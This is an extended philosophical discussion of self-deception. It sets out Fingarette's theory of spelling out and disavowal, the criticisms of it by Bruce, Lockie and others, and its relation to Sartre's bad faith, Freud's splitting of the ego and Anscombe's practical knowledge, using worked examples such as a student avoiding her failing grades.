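Fingarette thinks we can describe consciousness in more than one way, and he proposes a description on which "we are doers, active rather than passive". He doesn't try to prove that the old picture is false. Instead, he compares the two descriptions to different ways of describing depression. A depressed person may speak of a heavy weight, of dark shadows or of guilt, and be describing the same feeling each time, but the talk of guilt does more to help someone understand the feeling than the talk of weight. The argument is modest, because it gives us a reason to accept the new description only if that description makes better sense of self-deception than the old one.

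### Spelling out

Fingarette's new description treats becoming explicitly conscious of something as exercising a skill, which he models on the skill of saying what one is doing or experiencing. He calls it *spelling out*, in the everyday sense of "He let me know without actually spelling it out." A person spells out an *engagement*, his word for what someone is doing or undergoing as they themselves take it, such as an aim they pursue, a feeling they live through or a situation they respond to. Someone is *explicitly conscious* of an engagement when they have spelled it out and are not merely responding to it.

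Spelling out is closely related to speech, but Fingarette admits that he doesn't know exactly how. A person can do it with a fragment of a sentence, or without saying anything, even silently. Fingarette uses speech only as a model, to avoid giving a definitive account.

Fingarette also holds that people usually don't spell out what they are engaged in. A woman planning a speech as she walks to work might slow down for a cyclist. If asked why, she could answer at once, but she didn't tell herself about the cyclist at the time and had no need to. There are exceptions, such as promising, where saying "I promise" is itself the act. Otherwise, Fingarette thinks, a person needs some special reason to make an engagement explicit. Nobody could spell out everything they are doing, so people are selective about what they spell out, and their selection isn't random.

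If Fingarette is right, Ellen's silence about her work needs less explanation than it does on the visual picture, where she fails to notice a truth in plain view. He thinks people leave most of what they do and feel unsaid, so we only need to explain why Ellen stays silent even when she has good reason to speak. He describes the self-deceiver as someone who "persistently avoids spelling-out some features of his engagement in the world", even when it would normally be appropriate to spell them out.

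Spelling out is a skill, and part of having a skill is judging when to use it. A good comedian, for example, knows not to tell jokes at a funeral. Similarly, someone who can make things explicit when there is reason to can also hold back when there is a stronger reason not to. Sight is different, because a person whose eyes are open can't hold back from seeing an object in front of them.

### Ellen's policy

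Fingarette's theory is about what people do and live through, and a grade is neither, so Ellen's story needs more detail. Suppose she could no longer follow the lectures from the third week on, guessed at most of the test questions and has felt uneasy about the course ever since. The engagement is then her struggle with biology. She already responds to it in many ways, such as sitting at the back, where the teacher is less likely to call on her, and taking the stairs that don't pass his office. She can do all this without telling herself that she is failing.

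She has reasons to spell it out, since she could then find a tutor or drop the course before the deadline. But suppose she has wanted to be a doctor since she was nine and can't bear to think that she won't become one. If she treats this as a stronger reason and acts on it, she has what Fingarette calls an overriding reason not to spell out her engagement. He explains more fully why it could matter so much to her in terms of *avowal*, which means accepting an engagement as one's own.

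Ellen's reason still applies when the results come out, when the email arrives and when a friend asks about her classes. Fingarette therefore says that the self-deceiver adopts a policy of not spelling out the engagement. Ellen doesn't have to weigh her reasons each time, just as someone who has given up meat doesn't have to reconsider at every meal.

Ellen also has to avoid spelling out the policy itself. If she told herself "I'm leaving that email unopened so that I won't have to admit I'm failing", she would have admitted it. Her reasons for not spelling out her struggles are therefore also reasons for not spelling out that she has assessed the situation and decided to avoid the subject. Fingarette calls such a policy self-covering. He solves the dynamic paradox differently from Mele, who denies that Ellen has any plan to deceive herself. Fingarette allows that she is acting purposefully,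 but her purpose is to leave something unsaid, and she can do that without first tricking herself into a false belief.

By now she can't explain a good deal of her behaviour. She has run away from a teacher and left an email unread. Her friends may ask why, and she may wonder herself. So she fills the gaps with what Fingarette calls a cover story. In this story, she had a bus to catch, the teacher fusses over everybody, and she doesn't need to see her results because she knows she missed nothing. The story has to fit the facts that she and others can't ignore, so it tends to grow. It also begins to affect what she does, because once she has said she was late for the bus, she has a reason to get on it.

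Ellen needs a cover story for her dread too. In his discussion of Freud, Fingarette says that a person can become conscious of the anxiety behind a defence, but not of what the anxiety is about, because that is what they are defending themselves against. They may feel the anxiety as a general unease, or attach it to something else. Ellen could admit that her stomach turned over when her phone buzzed, but blame her lunch. She would be reporting the feeling but misreporting its object, which would explain how she can feel dread and still speak so confidently.

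Fingarette can also explain why a friend's question doesn't end the self-deception, which was a serious problem for Demos. The question draws Ellen's attention to biology, but spelling something out is a further act, and she can refuse to do it no matter what she is attending to.

### Whether someone has to watch over the policy

A critic might say the policy needs a conscious overseer. Ellen leaves the email headed "your class performance" unread, but presumably she opens the one about her library fine, so something in her must tell the two apart. If she does it by thinking "this one would force me to admit I'm failing", she has spelled it out and the policy has failed. If some hidden part of her does it, Fingarette has brought back the deceiving subagent that made Pears's theory so hard to accept.

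He has to answer that sorting, too, is something people can do without spelling it out. Consider a dinner guest who knows that her host has just divorced. She steers the conversation away from weddings, a mutual friend's honeymoon, and then the question of who is looking after the dog. She made no list of forbidden subjects beforehand and doesn't comment to herself on each one, yet she recognises them as they come up. She does this out of tact, and Ellen could presumably do the same out of fear.

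Fingarette uses the same idea to avoid a regress in Freud's theory. Suppose a man represses his anger at his father and is unaware of repressing it. Something must also keep the repression out of his consciousness. If a second defence does this, a third must hide the second, and so on. The series could stop at a defence the man could notice, but then it would be hard to explain why patients in therapy resist discovering their defences. Fingarette replies that one refusal is enough. The man can't tell himself that he is holding back his anger without telling himself that he is angry, so in refusing to spell out the anger he also refuses to spell out the defence.

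If someone asked the tactful guest in the car home what she had been doing, she would say immediately that she had been avoiding the subject of the divorce. Ellen gives no such answer, even to herself. The self-covering part of the policy is supposed to explain this difference. On Bruce's interpretation, the policy covers itself because it is logically impossible to spell it out and still avoid spelling out the engagement.

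That is too strong. Ellen can say "I'd rather not think about my marks" and so report that she is avoiding the subject without saying that her marks are bad. Holton's wilfully ignorant person, who cheerfully admits to ignoring certain facts, does the same. The only thing Ellen can't consistently give is the full reason for her avoidance. If she won't admit even to the avoidance, it must be because admitting it invites the question of what she is afraid of finding. This repairs Fingarette's account more than it refutes it, but it implies that self-deceivers should sometimes come close to admitting what they are doing, especially with people who won't press them. They do seem to do this, as when someone laughs and says "Don't ask me about biology."

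Bruce also objects to the word "policy". He thinks people can have a policy only if they adopt it explicitly, in words, so Ellen would break hers by adopting it. This definition is too narrow. A man can have a policy of not answering the phone during dinner without ever having stated it, even to himself. But Bruce is right that the theory can do without the word, because Ellen's overriding reason, as long as it lasts, explains why she keeps avoiding the subject.

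### Whether Ellen knows

It is hard to tell whether Fingarette thinks the self-deceiver knows the truth. He observes that self-deceivers pursue their engagements with such purpose and ingenuity that we want to say they must know what they are doing. But he treats this as an idiom for how purposeful their conduct is, and advises philosophers not to persist in questions like "Does he really know?"

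Bruce thinks this only ignores the paradox. He also thinks that Fingarette's own explanation commits him to an answer. Applied to Ellen, his argument has four steps:

1. Ellen doesn't become explicitly conscious that she is failing because she has an overriding reason not to.
2. Her reason can explain this only if it would otherwise have been possible for her to become explicitly conscious of it.
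3. Nobody can be conscious that something is so unless they know that it is so.
4. Therefore Ellen knows that she is failing.

The second step is the important one. Suppose a man's brother has been stealing from him. The man doesn't suspect it, and he would be heartbroken to admit it. He has an excellent reason not to tell himself that his brother is a thief, but that reason doesn't explain his silence, because his ignorance already does. Bruce calls such a reason "inoperative". If Ellen's reason does explain her silence, she can't be ignorant in the same way.

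The argument is good against Fingarette's evasiveness, but it doesn't refute Mele. It assumes that Ellen refuses to spell out the truth that she is failing. Mele could say that she doesn't know how she did, and that she refuses to spell out a suspicion, such as "I may well have failed those tests". Every part of Fingarette's mechanism would still work, because she could have an overriding reason not to dwell on a suspicion, avoid whatever might bring it up and invent a cover story for her behaviour. So one can accept that people withhold explicit consciousness for a reason without accepting that self-deceivers know the truth.

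Bruce also objects that people deceive themselves about things that are not their own doing. A husband may deceive himself about his wife's affair, but the purposes behind the affair are hers and give us no reason to think he knows about it. We suspect that he knows because he so purposefully avoids becoming explicitly conscious of it. Bruce's point about evidence seems right, but it is less damaging to Fingarette's theory, because an engagement can be a situation someone responds to, and the husband may be responding every day to a marriage he takes to be failing.

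### The husband who sees the car

Bruce's revision of the theory centers on the husband, whom he calls M. Bruce begins with an ambiguity in Fingarette, who often writes as if being conscious of something were the same as being explicitly conscious of it. If they are the same, Fingarette's explanation leads back to the paradox it was meant to remove.

Two of Bruce's examples show why. Smith has a policy of never lying. He asks Jones for a large loan, and when Jones wants it repaid within two weeks, Smith tells him that he can't do that. Smith was honest because of his policy only if he saw that a lie might have got him the loan. If that never occurred to him, or if he was honest only because he feared what the violent Jones does to liars, his policy doesn't explain his honesty. Thompson is 47, vain and worried about his age, and his policy is to avoid being conscious of it. To follow this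 policy, he must sometimes recognise that he has a reason to face being 47 and that facing it would break the policy. He can't recognise either without being conscious that he is 47.

Bruce's solution is that self-deceivers are often conscious of the truth but never willingly make that consciousness explicit. He thinks philosophers have missed this because they assume that consciousness needs a vehicle, such as words, a mental image or a perception. His counterexample is a man who stares into a fire, brooding about his wife's infidelity. The man says nothing to himself and pictures nothing. If a friend asks what he is thinking about, he can answer, and the friend would have no reason to doubt him on learning that no words or images had passed through his mind.

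One afternoon M drives home early and sees a gold Buick parked a few yards from his house. He recognises it as his wife's lover's. Heat rushes over his body, he feels heavy and sick, and he can't bring himself to look at the house. He has no image of the affair and says nothing to himself about it. Instead he says to himself, "My God! What's happening to me?", opens his eyes wide and grips the wheel as though he were having some kind of attack. When it passes, he tells himself that he has been working too hard and drives to a bar by a lake.

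In Bruce's view, M was conscious of the affair as soon as he saw the car, because he reacted to his wife's lover being at the house, not merely to a parked Buick. He could have lowered the risk of becoming conscious of it by staying away from the street, as a careful driver lowers the risk of an accident, but he had no choice about it once he had recognised the car. He did, however, put on a performance of being ill, which kept his consciousness of the affair from turning into an acknowledgement of it. Fingarette was therefore half right, because acknowledging a truth is something people do, but becoming conscious of it is something that happens to them.

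Acknowledgement in this sense doesn't require words. If M learned of the affair and moved his pillows into the guest room because of it, he would have acknowledged it without speaking. Words aren't enough either, since a man who happened to joke about his wife's lover without any awareness of the affair would not be acknowledging anything. Bruce defines explicit consciousness as consciousness that makes something a person says, pictures or does into an acknowledgement of the truth. The cover story therefore also keeps M's actions from being acknowledgements. He could move to the guest room and explain that his wife's tossing and turning keeps him awake. Without that story, the move would be an acknowledgement.

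Bruce also uses this to explain why self-deceivers so often deny the truth outright when saying they aren't sure would seem safer. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Pugmire, in which an official who has lost several jobs through incompetence blames unfair circumstances, and feels a sinking sensation as he does so. If the official left the question open, he would be committed to considering the evidence, which he knows is overwhelming, and refusing to consider it would look like an admission. Denying the charge lets him treat the matter as closed. Ellen's remark that she missed nothing works the same way. "I don't know how I did" would be closer to the truth, but her friend could reply that the results are on the door.

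The car case is less persuasive as evidence that real self-deceivers are conscious of the truth. Bruce stipulates that M knows the car and whose it is, but a sudden suspicion could produce the same heat and nausea in a man who did not know that his wife was unfaithful. We are convinced that the man by the fire was brooding about his wife because he says so when asked. M would say that he had been taken ill, so we have to infer what he was conscious of from how his body reacted, against his own account. The example shows that Bruce's description is coherent, but gives little reason to think that it is true of many people.

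### Pretending with nobody to fool

Bruce holds that when self-deceivers are conscious of the truth, they commonly feign ignorance of it. He points out that feigning need not be deceit, because people can pretend without wanting to fool anyone. A child who plays at being a mother isn't trying to make her family believe that she is one. In Eugene O'Neill's play *The Iceman Cometh*, the regulars at Harry Hope's bar all live by pretences that the others see through and tease them about, mostly in good humour. They become truly angry only when someone, usually the salesman Hickey, presses them to acknowledge the truth. Their pretences can't be meant to fool the others, so Bruce concludes that the regulars pretend in order to avoid acknowledging the truth.

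This fits the bar well, but it creates a difficulty about sincerity. On Bruce's view, Ellen may be conscious that she is failing when she tells her friend that she is doing well. If she means her friend to accept this, she is lying. Bruce can say that her main purpose is to avoid acknowledging the truth, whatever her friend comes to think. But he also says that most self-deceivers have further reasons for feigning ignorance, such as hiding what they know from people who might press them about it. If that is why Ellen denies that she is failing, she is trying to mislead her friend, and her denial isn't sincere.

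Bruce is under some pressure to accept this, because he holds that people can't be mistaken about their own thoughts. If M sincerely said that his wife had not been on his mind when he saw the car, Bruce would have to agree, and so conclude that M was not conscious of the affair. To avoid that conclusion, Bruce has to say that M is pretending. Fingarette never says clearly what state Ellen is in before she spells anything out. This vagueness makes it easier for him to treat her as sincere, but it also makes his view harder to test.

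Bruce's account of the self-deceiver's motive is too strict. He says self-deceivers avoid acknowledging the truth because they fear it would crush them with grief, guilt, shame or a similar emotion. To be crushed is to lose all interest in life and believe it will never return. On this account, anyone who avoids a truth for a lesser reason is not deceiving themselves. He admits that he has no "knock-down arguments" for this, and it would exclude many ordinary cases. Rex deceived himself about his rejected paper, and nothing suggests he feared losing all interest in life. Ellen might be in despair over medical school, or she might only be dreading an awkward phone call to her parents.

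Bruce's account of why self-deceivers seem unable to admit the truth doesn't depend on so strong a motive. He imagines a boy whose mother has caught him misbehaving and who has to tell his father what he did. The boy knows what he did but can't bring himself to say it. He stays silent because he is more afraid of speaking than of not speaking, not because a force beyond his control stops him, and his parents can get him to speak by threatening or coaxing him. Bruce thinks the self-deceiver's inability is of the same kind, which would make it more like being unable to face the truth than being unable to see it.

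### The 1998 essay

Nearly thirty years after the book, Fingarette wrote another essay on the subject, "Self-Deception Needs No Explaining" (1998), which is included as an extra chapter in the book's new edition (Fingarette, 2000). He was still impatient with the debate. Dohmeyer (2018), in *The Pervasive Quality of Self-Deception*, quotes him as saying that the discussions of self-deception "have been fundamentally misguided from the very start".

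As Dohmeyer summarises the argument, people constantly take account of things they are not attending to and respond to them intelligently and flexibly. A woman reading in a café ignores the conversations around her, but she moves her cup when the waiter needs the space and looks up if someone at the next table says her name. She must have been taking some account of the talk to notice her name. On this view, self-deception depends on the same ordinary ability. Ellen takes account of her trouble in biology and steers around it while she attends to other things, which requires no divided mind or other special mechanism.

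This looks more like a simplification of the 1969 theory than a replacement. The claim that people take account of more than they attend to is very close to the earlier claim that they respond to more than they spell out. Both are meant to show that people can act purposefully without being explicitly conscious of their purpose. The essay's argument has the advantage of not depending on the idea that consciousness is a skill, which was the most speculative part of the book.

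But the essay's simpler version explains less. The woman in the café looks up because her name matters to her. Ellen's grades matter a great deal to her, so if importance normally draws attention, a message about them should draw hers. In the book's account, she has an overriding reason not to spell out what the message concerns, which can explain why it doesn't draw her attention, or why she leaves it unread even when it does. Without some such reason, the essay explains how her behaviour is possible but not why it takes this form.

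The point about attention also doesn't favour Fingarette over his rivals. Dohmeyer uses it to defend a version of Mele's theory, adding the condition that the self-deceiver lacks sufficient motivation to find out the truth. Mele's Ellen can also avoid a subject without attending to it, whether she is avoiding something she knows or something she only suspects.

The larger gap concerns Ellen's answer when her friend asks about biology. She says that she is doing well and that the teacher fusses. If someone asked the woman in the café whether the people behind her were talking, she would listen for a moment and say yes. She wouldn't deny it or invent a reason for having moved her cup. Inattention might explain why Ellen hadn't mentioned her difficulties before her friend asked, but to explain her answer, Fingarette still needs the refusal and the cover story from his book.

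## Disavowal: refusing an engagement as one's own

According to Fingarette, Ellen refuses to accept the struggle with biology as hers because, if she admitted that she can't follow a biology course, she would have to give up her picture of herself as a future doctor.

### Accepting something as one's own

Fingarette distinguishes the individual from the person to explain how people come to *avow* their engagements, or accept them as their own. An individual is a human being with aims, feelings and habits, whether or not they avow them. The individual becomes a person as they come to avow some of these. A toddler who snatches another child's toy is pursuing an aim, but he doesn't yet think of himself as someone who snatches. As Loxterkamp sets out the theory, what people avow tends to match their actual engagements more closely as they mature. Self-deception becomes possible where the two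 still conflict.

Avowing an engagement is different from discovering it. In a passage that Loxterkamp quotes, Fingarette describes avowal as an acceptance that "establishes something as his for him". A man may learn from a blood test that he is a child's father, but no test can settle whether he will acknowledge the child and help to bring her up, because that depends on what he does. Ellen's struggle exists whether or not she avows it, but she must avow it to make it something she answers for and takes into account in her plans.

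To *disavow* an engagement is to go on with it while refusing to accept it as one's own. Fingarette thinks people do so when avowing it would be "unmanageably destructive to the person". The engagement only has to clash badly with those the person has already accepted and fitted together; it need not be wicked. People with exacting standards therefore have more reason to deceive themselves than people with lax ones, since a man who doesn't mind being a coward has no motive to disown his fear.

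Loxterkamp doubts that this takes self-deception beyond belief. Aims, motives and feelings all involve beliefs, he says, so self-deception about an aim may just be self-deception about those beliefs. Mele could accept everything in Ellen's story and add that she falsely believes she isn't struggling. But the father in the example may refuse to acknowledge his daughter without holding any false belief about her, so refusing to accept something is different from being wrong about it. The idea of disavowal leaves open whether self-deceivers are also wrong.

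### What happens to a disavowed engagement

Fingarette thinks disavowal affects how the engagement develops. Suppose Paul, who prides himself on being a generous brother, has envied his sister ever since her first novel sold well. If he avowed the envy, he could compare it with the other things he cares about. He might see that it was unfair to her, or remember that he never wanted to write novels. Because he disavows it, the envy is cut off from his other aims and from the standards he applies to the rest of his conduct.

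People also pursue an engagement more crudely when they disavow it. Paul forgets the launch party, tells an embarrassing story about his sister at dinner and gives her a grammar book for her birthday. A brother who admitted his envy might have done something more useful, such as asking her how she found an agent. Loxterkamp quotes Fingarette's explanation that people need to spell things out for "sophisticated planning and assessment of complex engagements", and that those who can't do so lose a good deal of self-control.

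Paul can't speak for his envy either. If his sister asks what she has done to annoy him, he has only a cover story to offer, so he can't apologise, explain himself or ask her for anything. Pedrini (2012), in *Philosophy of Self-Deception*, summarises a similar view of the harm from Carla Bagnoli, who thinks self-deception helps to keep the self stable but undermines people's authority over their own mental lives.

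The claim that disavowed engagements are crude seems to conflict with Fingarette's remark that self-deceivers pursue their engagements with great ingenuity. Ellen, for example, is rather good at avoiding her teacher. Perhaps self-deceivers are crude only in long-range planning. Ellen can dodge a conversation in a corridor without spelling anything out, but to rescue her degree she would have to work out what she had missed and plan how to catch up. Fingarette needs only the claim about long-range planning, and it would be surprising if every disavowed engagement were also clumsy from moment to moment.

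### Ignorance, change of mind and hypocrisy

People can fail to acknowledge what they are doing without disavowing it, most simply out of ignorance. In *Depth psychology and self-deception*, Lockie (2003) considers a man who has sex with men in a society with no label for homosexuality. He doesn't think of himself as homosexual, but he isn't refusing to, because he has never had the idea. If a visitor explained the word to him, he might agree that it applied.

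People can also act against what they say about themselves after a change of mind. Loxterkamp describes resolving not to smoke until the next day, then getting lost in thought and finding, to his chagrin, that he has just lit a cigarette. He admits the lapse as soon as he notices it. Larger changes take longer. *Backsliding and Bad Faith* describes an aspirant called Samantha, who has changed how she thinks of herself and committed to living differently but doesn't yet see the world in the new way. She might look like a self-deceiver to an observer, but she hopes to close the gap between how she thinks of herself and how she lives, whereas Paul won't admit that there is one.

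Hypocrites admit the truth to themselves but hide it from other people. For example, a councillor who campaigns against second homes might keep a seaside cottage in his wife's name. He knows the cottage is really his, so he can plan around it, insure it and discuss it frankly with his accountant. Paul can't discuss his envy with anyone because he doesn't admit it to himself.

Loxterkamp thinks that confronting self-deceivers, which may seem an easy way to tell disavowal from these other conditions, exposes a weakness in Fingarette's theory. If we describe the engagement to them, they will presumably understand us, and to understand us they must attend to what we say. But then they have already broken their supposed policy of not spelling out the engagement.

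This objection fails because spelling something out takes more than having the right words in mind. Paul can understand "You're jealous of me", repeat it to his wife and wonder why his sister would think so, without accepting it. He treats it as a remark about what she thinks. His disavowal is therefore a refusal to say "I'm jealous of her" and mean it. This reply saves Fingarette's theory, but it makes avowal more basic than the skill of spelling out, since a person can exercise most of that skill and still disavow.

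### Sartre on bad faith

Fingarette develops these ideas partly by reworking Sartre, who holds in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that being human is the same as being free. People find this freedom hard to bear, so they pretend to themselves that something has fixed what they are or what they must do. Sartre calls this pretence *bad faith*, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as making oneself out to be more like a thing than one is.

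One of Sartre's best-known examples is a woman on a first date whose companion takes her hand. Leaving it there means agreeing to flirt, but pulling it away would spoil the evening. She leaves it there without noticing, because she has begun to talk earnestly about life. Her hand rests in his like an object that has nothing to do with her. In Fingarette's terms, she continues the engagement but disavows it.

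She must in some way be aware of her hand, or she would have no reason to start talking about life just then. Sartre allows for this by distinguishing awareness from reflection. A man counting cigarettes is thinking about the cigarettes, not about himself. But if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre calls the awareness the man had all along *non-thetic*, meaning it accompanied the counting without making the counting an object of thought.

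This is close to Fingarette's distinction between responding to an engagement and spelling it out. But the man with the cigarettes answers immediately, whereas the woman, if asked about her hand, might be offended by the question. Both were aware of something without reflecting on it, so a lack of reflection can't explain why only one would give a straight answer. To explain that, Fingarette also needs his claim that people can refrain from using the skill of spelling out.

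Freud's followers would say that something in the woman's mind keeps the truth from her. Freud called it the censor, and supposed that it stops unacceptable drives from becoming conscious. Sartre's argument against the censor, in a passage that Lockie quotes, has four steps:

1. The censor blocks some drives and lets others through.
2. To do this, it has to recognise which ones it should repress.
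3. It can't recognise them without being aware of doing so, because "All knowing is consciousness of knowing."
4. The censor is therefore conscious of the truth that it hides, and so is in the same position as the self-deceiver whose behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Lockie replies that the third step begs the question. Freud's theory requires the censor to register a drive, and Sartre assumes that whatever registers something is conscious of it. People process a great deal without being conscious of it. A driver may change gear because the engine is straining without being conscious of hearing it.

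That is a good reply to the argument as Sartre states it. It doesn't show that the censor's job is simple, and Lockie doesn't think it is. A low-level mechanism might pick out a loud bang or one's own name, but picking out every memory, joke and letter that bears on an unwelcome truth requires understanding what they mean. Lockie and Sartre therefore agree that something in the self-deceiver must understand the truth, and disagree about whether this understanding must be conscious. The psychologist Harold Sackeim, whom Lockie quotes with approval, saw "little difference" between unconscious ideas and Sartre's non-thetic knowledge.

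### Freud on the splitting of the ego

The other source that Fingarette reworks is a short paper Freud wrote in 1938, part of which appears in *On Freud's Splitting of the Ego in the Process of Defence*. Freud considers a child who must either give up a pleasure or face a frightening threat. Instead, the child rejects the prohibition and keeps the pleasure, but also recognises the danger and develops a fear as a symptom. Freud calls this solution ingenious, but says it leaves the child with "a rift in the ego which never heals", because both reactions persist side by side.

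In Freud's theory, the *ego* is the part of the mind that deals with reality, and people normally expect it to hold their various attitudes together. Freud had connected splits in the ego with psychosis and fetishism. According to the encyclopedia entry *Splitting of the Ego in the Process of Defence*, he later regarded them as a universal feature of neuroses too.

Translators also often render Freud's *Verleugnung* as "disavowal", but he means the rejection of some piece of reality. In Fingarette's sense, people disavow an engagement of their own. The entry *Splitting of the Ego* explains that splitting is more complex than Freud's disavowal because it involves two contradictory attitudes at once.

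Fingarette's *Self-Deception and the Splitting of the Ego* (1982) describes the split as something the ego does. In defence, he writes, it is as if the ego said "this is not-me", and he calls the splitting "a motivated strategy". Laurance (1974), who also compares Freudian defence with self-deception, expresses the ego's denial as "I am not aware of/that P", which is a claim to ignorance. Fingarette instead explains the apparent ignorance by the ego's refusal to own something.

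Fingarette thinks that the ego disowns more than a bare impulse. Take one of Lockie's examples. Joe is a married man in the military who has sex with strangers in public lavatories. He dwells on memories of his wedding and on how macho his comrades think he is, and when he remembers the encounters, he quickly turns his attention elsewhere. Yet presumably he knows where to go, takes precautions and has his own ideas about what he will and won't do there. Fingarette would call this part of Joe's life, with its own desires and rules, the nucleus of a *counter-ego*, a set of engagements organised rather like the ego but split off from it. He says that it includes elements of the *id* (Freud's name for the source of the drives) and of the *super-ego* (the standards a person has absorbed from parents and others). The idea was not new in 1982, since Fingarette's book already has a chapter called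 "Ego and Counter-Ego".

The idea helps to explain why telling a self-deceiver the truth is seldom enough. Joe doesn't lack information about where he spends his evenings. On Fingarette's account, a therapist tries to help him find some real satisfaction for the disowned desires that he can reconcile with the rest of his life, and to make it bearable for him to avow them. If this works, Joe becomes conscious of what he has been doing because he no longer needs to disown it. The therapist doesn't tell him whether to stay married. Fingarette quotes Freud's remark that the aim is to give the patient's ego "freedom to decide one way or the other".

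### Whether the inner deceiver has returned

Fingarette wanted to explain self-deception without a hidden deceiver, but he seems to have put a second self inside Joe. This counter-ego is what Joe disowns, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone, unlike the separate centre of agency in Pears's theory. Joe as he ordinarily thinks of himself, the husband and soldier, does the disowning. The real difficulty is explaining how he can recognise what he must disown without already having owned up to it.

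Lockie argues that a self-deceiver can't do this unless his mind has parts. Learning an unwelcome truth takes certain steps, such as attending to the evidence or spelling out what it means, and a self-deceiver fails to take at least one of them. Someone who has no motive for this failure isn't deceiving himself, and is like a person whose stroke has left him unable to notice something. But if he holds back because the step would reveal the truth, then, Lockie says, one part of his mind must already have taken the step to find out where it led, and must be keeping the result from another part.

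Lockie considers this a good reason to accept a divided mind. He thinks philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett long ago refuted the objection that any such part would be a little person. He also doesn't think a single censor has to do all the controlling. He uses "controller" to mean only whatever exercises control on a particular occasion.

However, one of Lockie's own examples shows that people don't always have to draw a conclusion in order to avoid it. Michael watched his mother die slowly of bowel cancer. He now avoids doctors, silences his family when they talk about illness and changes the channel when a medical programme comes on. When he develops an itchy, irregular mole, he does nothing about it. Lockie accepts that Michael may never have suspected skin cancer, because his dread of everything medical would be enough to keep him from finding out. If his mother had died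 of skin cancer, Michael would have known what such a mole might mean, and it would be more plausible that he had drawn the conclusion and fled from it. Some self-deceivers may therefore know roughly which subject to avoid without knowing what they would learn by looking into it.

Unlike the first Michael, Joe knows quite specifically which memories to avoid, but this doesn't show that he has spelled out what they mean. Lockie himself argues against Sartre that a censor can register a drive without being conscious of it. If that is right, Joe can recognise a memory as threatening without spelling it out, just as a tactful guest recognises a dangerous topic of conversation. Since Lockie relies on this distinction, he can't consistently deny it to Fingarette.

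Fingarette could still call whatever does the recognising a part of Joe's mind, and in this thin sense he probably does believe in parts. The remaining disagreement is about whose motives lie behind the refusal. Discussing a man much like Joe, Lockie suggests that one part of the mind desires men, another contains the social standards the man has absorbed, and a third prevents conflict by hiding each from the other. Fingarette doesn't need the third part. Joe wants to be a good husband and to keep his comrades' respect, and he would readily admit to both. These are reasons enough for him to disown whatever threatens them, so it seems unnecessary to invent a part of him that secretly has the same reasons.

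Lockie's theory would have the advantage if the disowned part of a person made and carried out plans against the rest. He mentions multiple personality and some strange results from hypnosis as possible examples. These may support his view of those conditions, but the case of a soldier who avoids thinking about his evenings supports the theory much less.

### Blaming the self-deceiver

Sartre and Freud lead to very different views of blame. For Sartre, bad faith is the act of a free person, and Lockie observes that he wanted above all to show that people are free enough to be responsible. Freud's patients come to him for help with something that has happened to them. Fingarette holds that self-deceivers are neither plainly responsible for what they disavow nor plainly excused.

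His reason is that disavowal damages the abilities on which responsibility depends. To answer fully for his envy, Paul would have to be able to judge it by his own standards, restrain it and explain himself to his sister. Disavowing it has made him less able to do any of these things, so treating him as a liar ignores how much control he has lost. But he isn't simply a victim, and treating him as ill ignores that he lost this control by disavowing his envy in order to be the generous brother he wants to be.

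Fingarette's early readers interpreted this very differently. Szabados, in *The Morality of Self-Deception*, treats him as an ally of Butler, who thought self-deception is always immoral. Loxterkamp complains that he turns self-deceivers into neurotics whom we can only pity. In Loxterkamp's view, this removes an important distinction between self-deceivers, who can recognise their mistake, and psychotics, who cannot. The complaint has some basis, since Fingarette does describe self-deceivers as victims of something like mental illness. But he could reply that the capacity to recognise the mistake comes in degrees. For example, Joe might be able to face the truth with a therapist's help but not alone.

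Loxterkamp also denies that Fingarette has shown self-deception to be intentional. The man who lit a cigarette out of habit acted with a purpose but without intending to. Similarly, the self-deceiver's policy may have a purpose, but it keeps people from knowing they have adopted it, so Loxterkamp concludes that they can't have intended to adopt it. Self-deception would then be something that happens to them. This matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, thinking of self-deception as intentional is attractive partly because it helps explain why self-deceivers seem responsible.

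But people are often to blame for things they didn't intend, as when a father forgets to collect his daughter from school. Nelkin, in *Responsibility and Self-Deception*, argues that self-deception can be culpable even if it results from a desire to believe something rather than from an intention. Galeotti, in *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers*, points out that on every account the process lies outside the person's direct and conscious control, which makes responsibility hard to explain. But she thinks we need to explain it to understand self-deception in politics. Her example is a government that deceives itself into believing that the country faces an imminent nuclear threat.

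A more serious objection is that Fingarette rewards people for refusing to accept responsibility. Suppose a second brother does everything that Paul does, but admits to himself that he is envious and doesn't care. On Fingarette's view, the second brother is fully responsible, while Paul is only partly so. Yet the two sisters have suffered the same insults, and Paul's excuse is that he wouldn't face what he was doing. Fingarette can blame Paul for the disavowal itself. But the more completely Paul hides his policy from himself, the harder it is to say when he had a fair chance to abandon it.

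The objection is right that Paul owes his sister an apology for the grammar book, whether or not he ever admits why he bought it. Fingarette is more persuasive about what Paul is able to do, since Paul can hardly work on an envy he won't accept as his. How much we should blame him depends largely on how many chances he has had to accept it. He has had few if nobody has ever questioned his behaviour, whereas Ellen has had several, from her teacher and her friends.

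## Knowing what one is doing while unable to say it

When Paul buys his sister a grammar book, he deceives himself about his own conduct. Most philosophical examples of self-deception concern other things, such as a wife's fidelity or the course of an illness. In *Reconciling Practical Knowledge with Self-Deception*, Marcus (2019) argues that philosophers have largely overlooked people who deceive themselves about what they are intentionally doing. His simplest example is a man who keeps finishing his younger brother's sentences. The man sincerely insists that he is being helpful, but he does it to undermine his brother.

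Marcus thinks that this man knows what he is doing. His reasons come from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view of intentional action.

### Anscombe on practical knowledge

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reasons. Suppose a woman is carrying a ladder across her garden. If someone asks why, she can say that she wants to get the cat off the roof. If someone asks why she is trampling the tulips, she may say that she didn't know she was. The question then doesn't apply, and she isn't trampling them intentionally. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention*, Anscombe also thinks the question doesn't apply if people know what they are doing only because they have noticed it, as the woman might if she heard the stems snap.

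It follows that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it, and can say so, without observing themselves. Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge*. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought. Practical knowledge is more like the shopper's list, because it guides what happens and doesn't merely record it.

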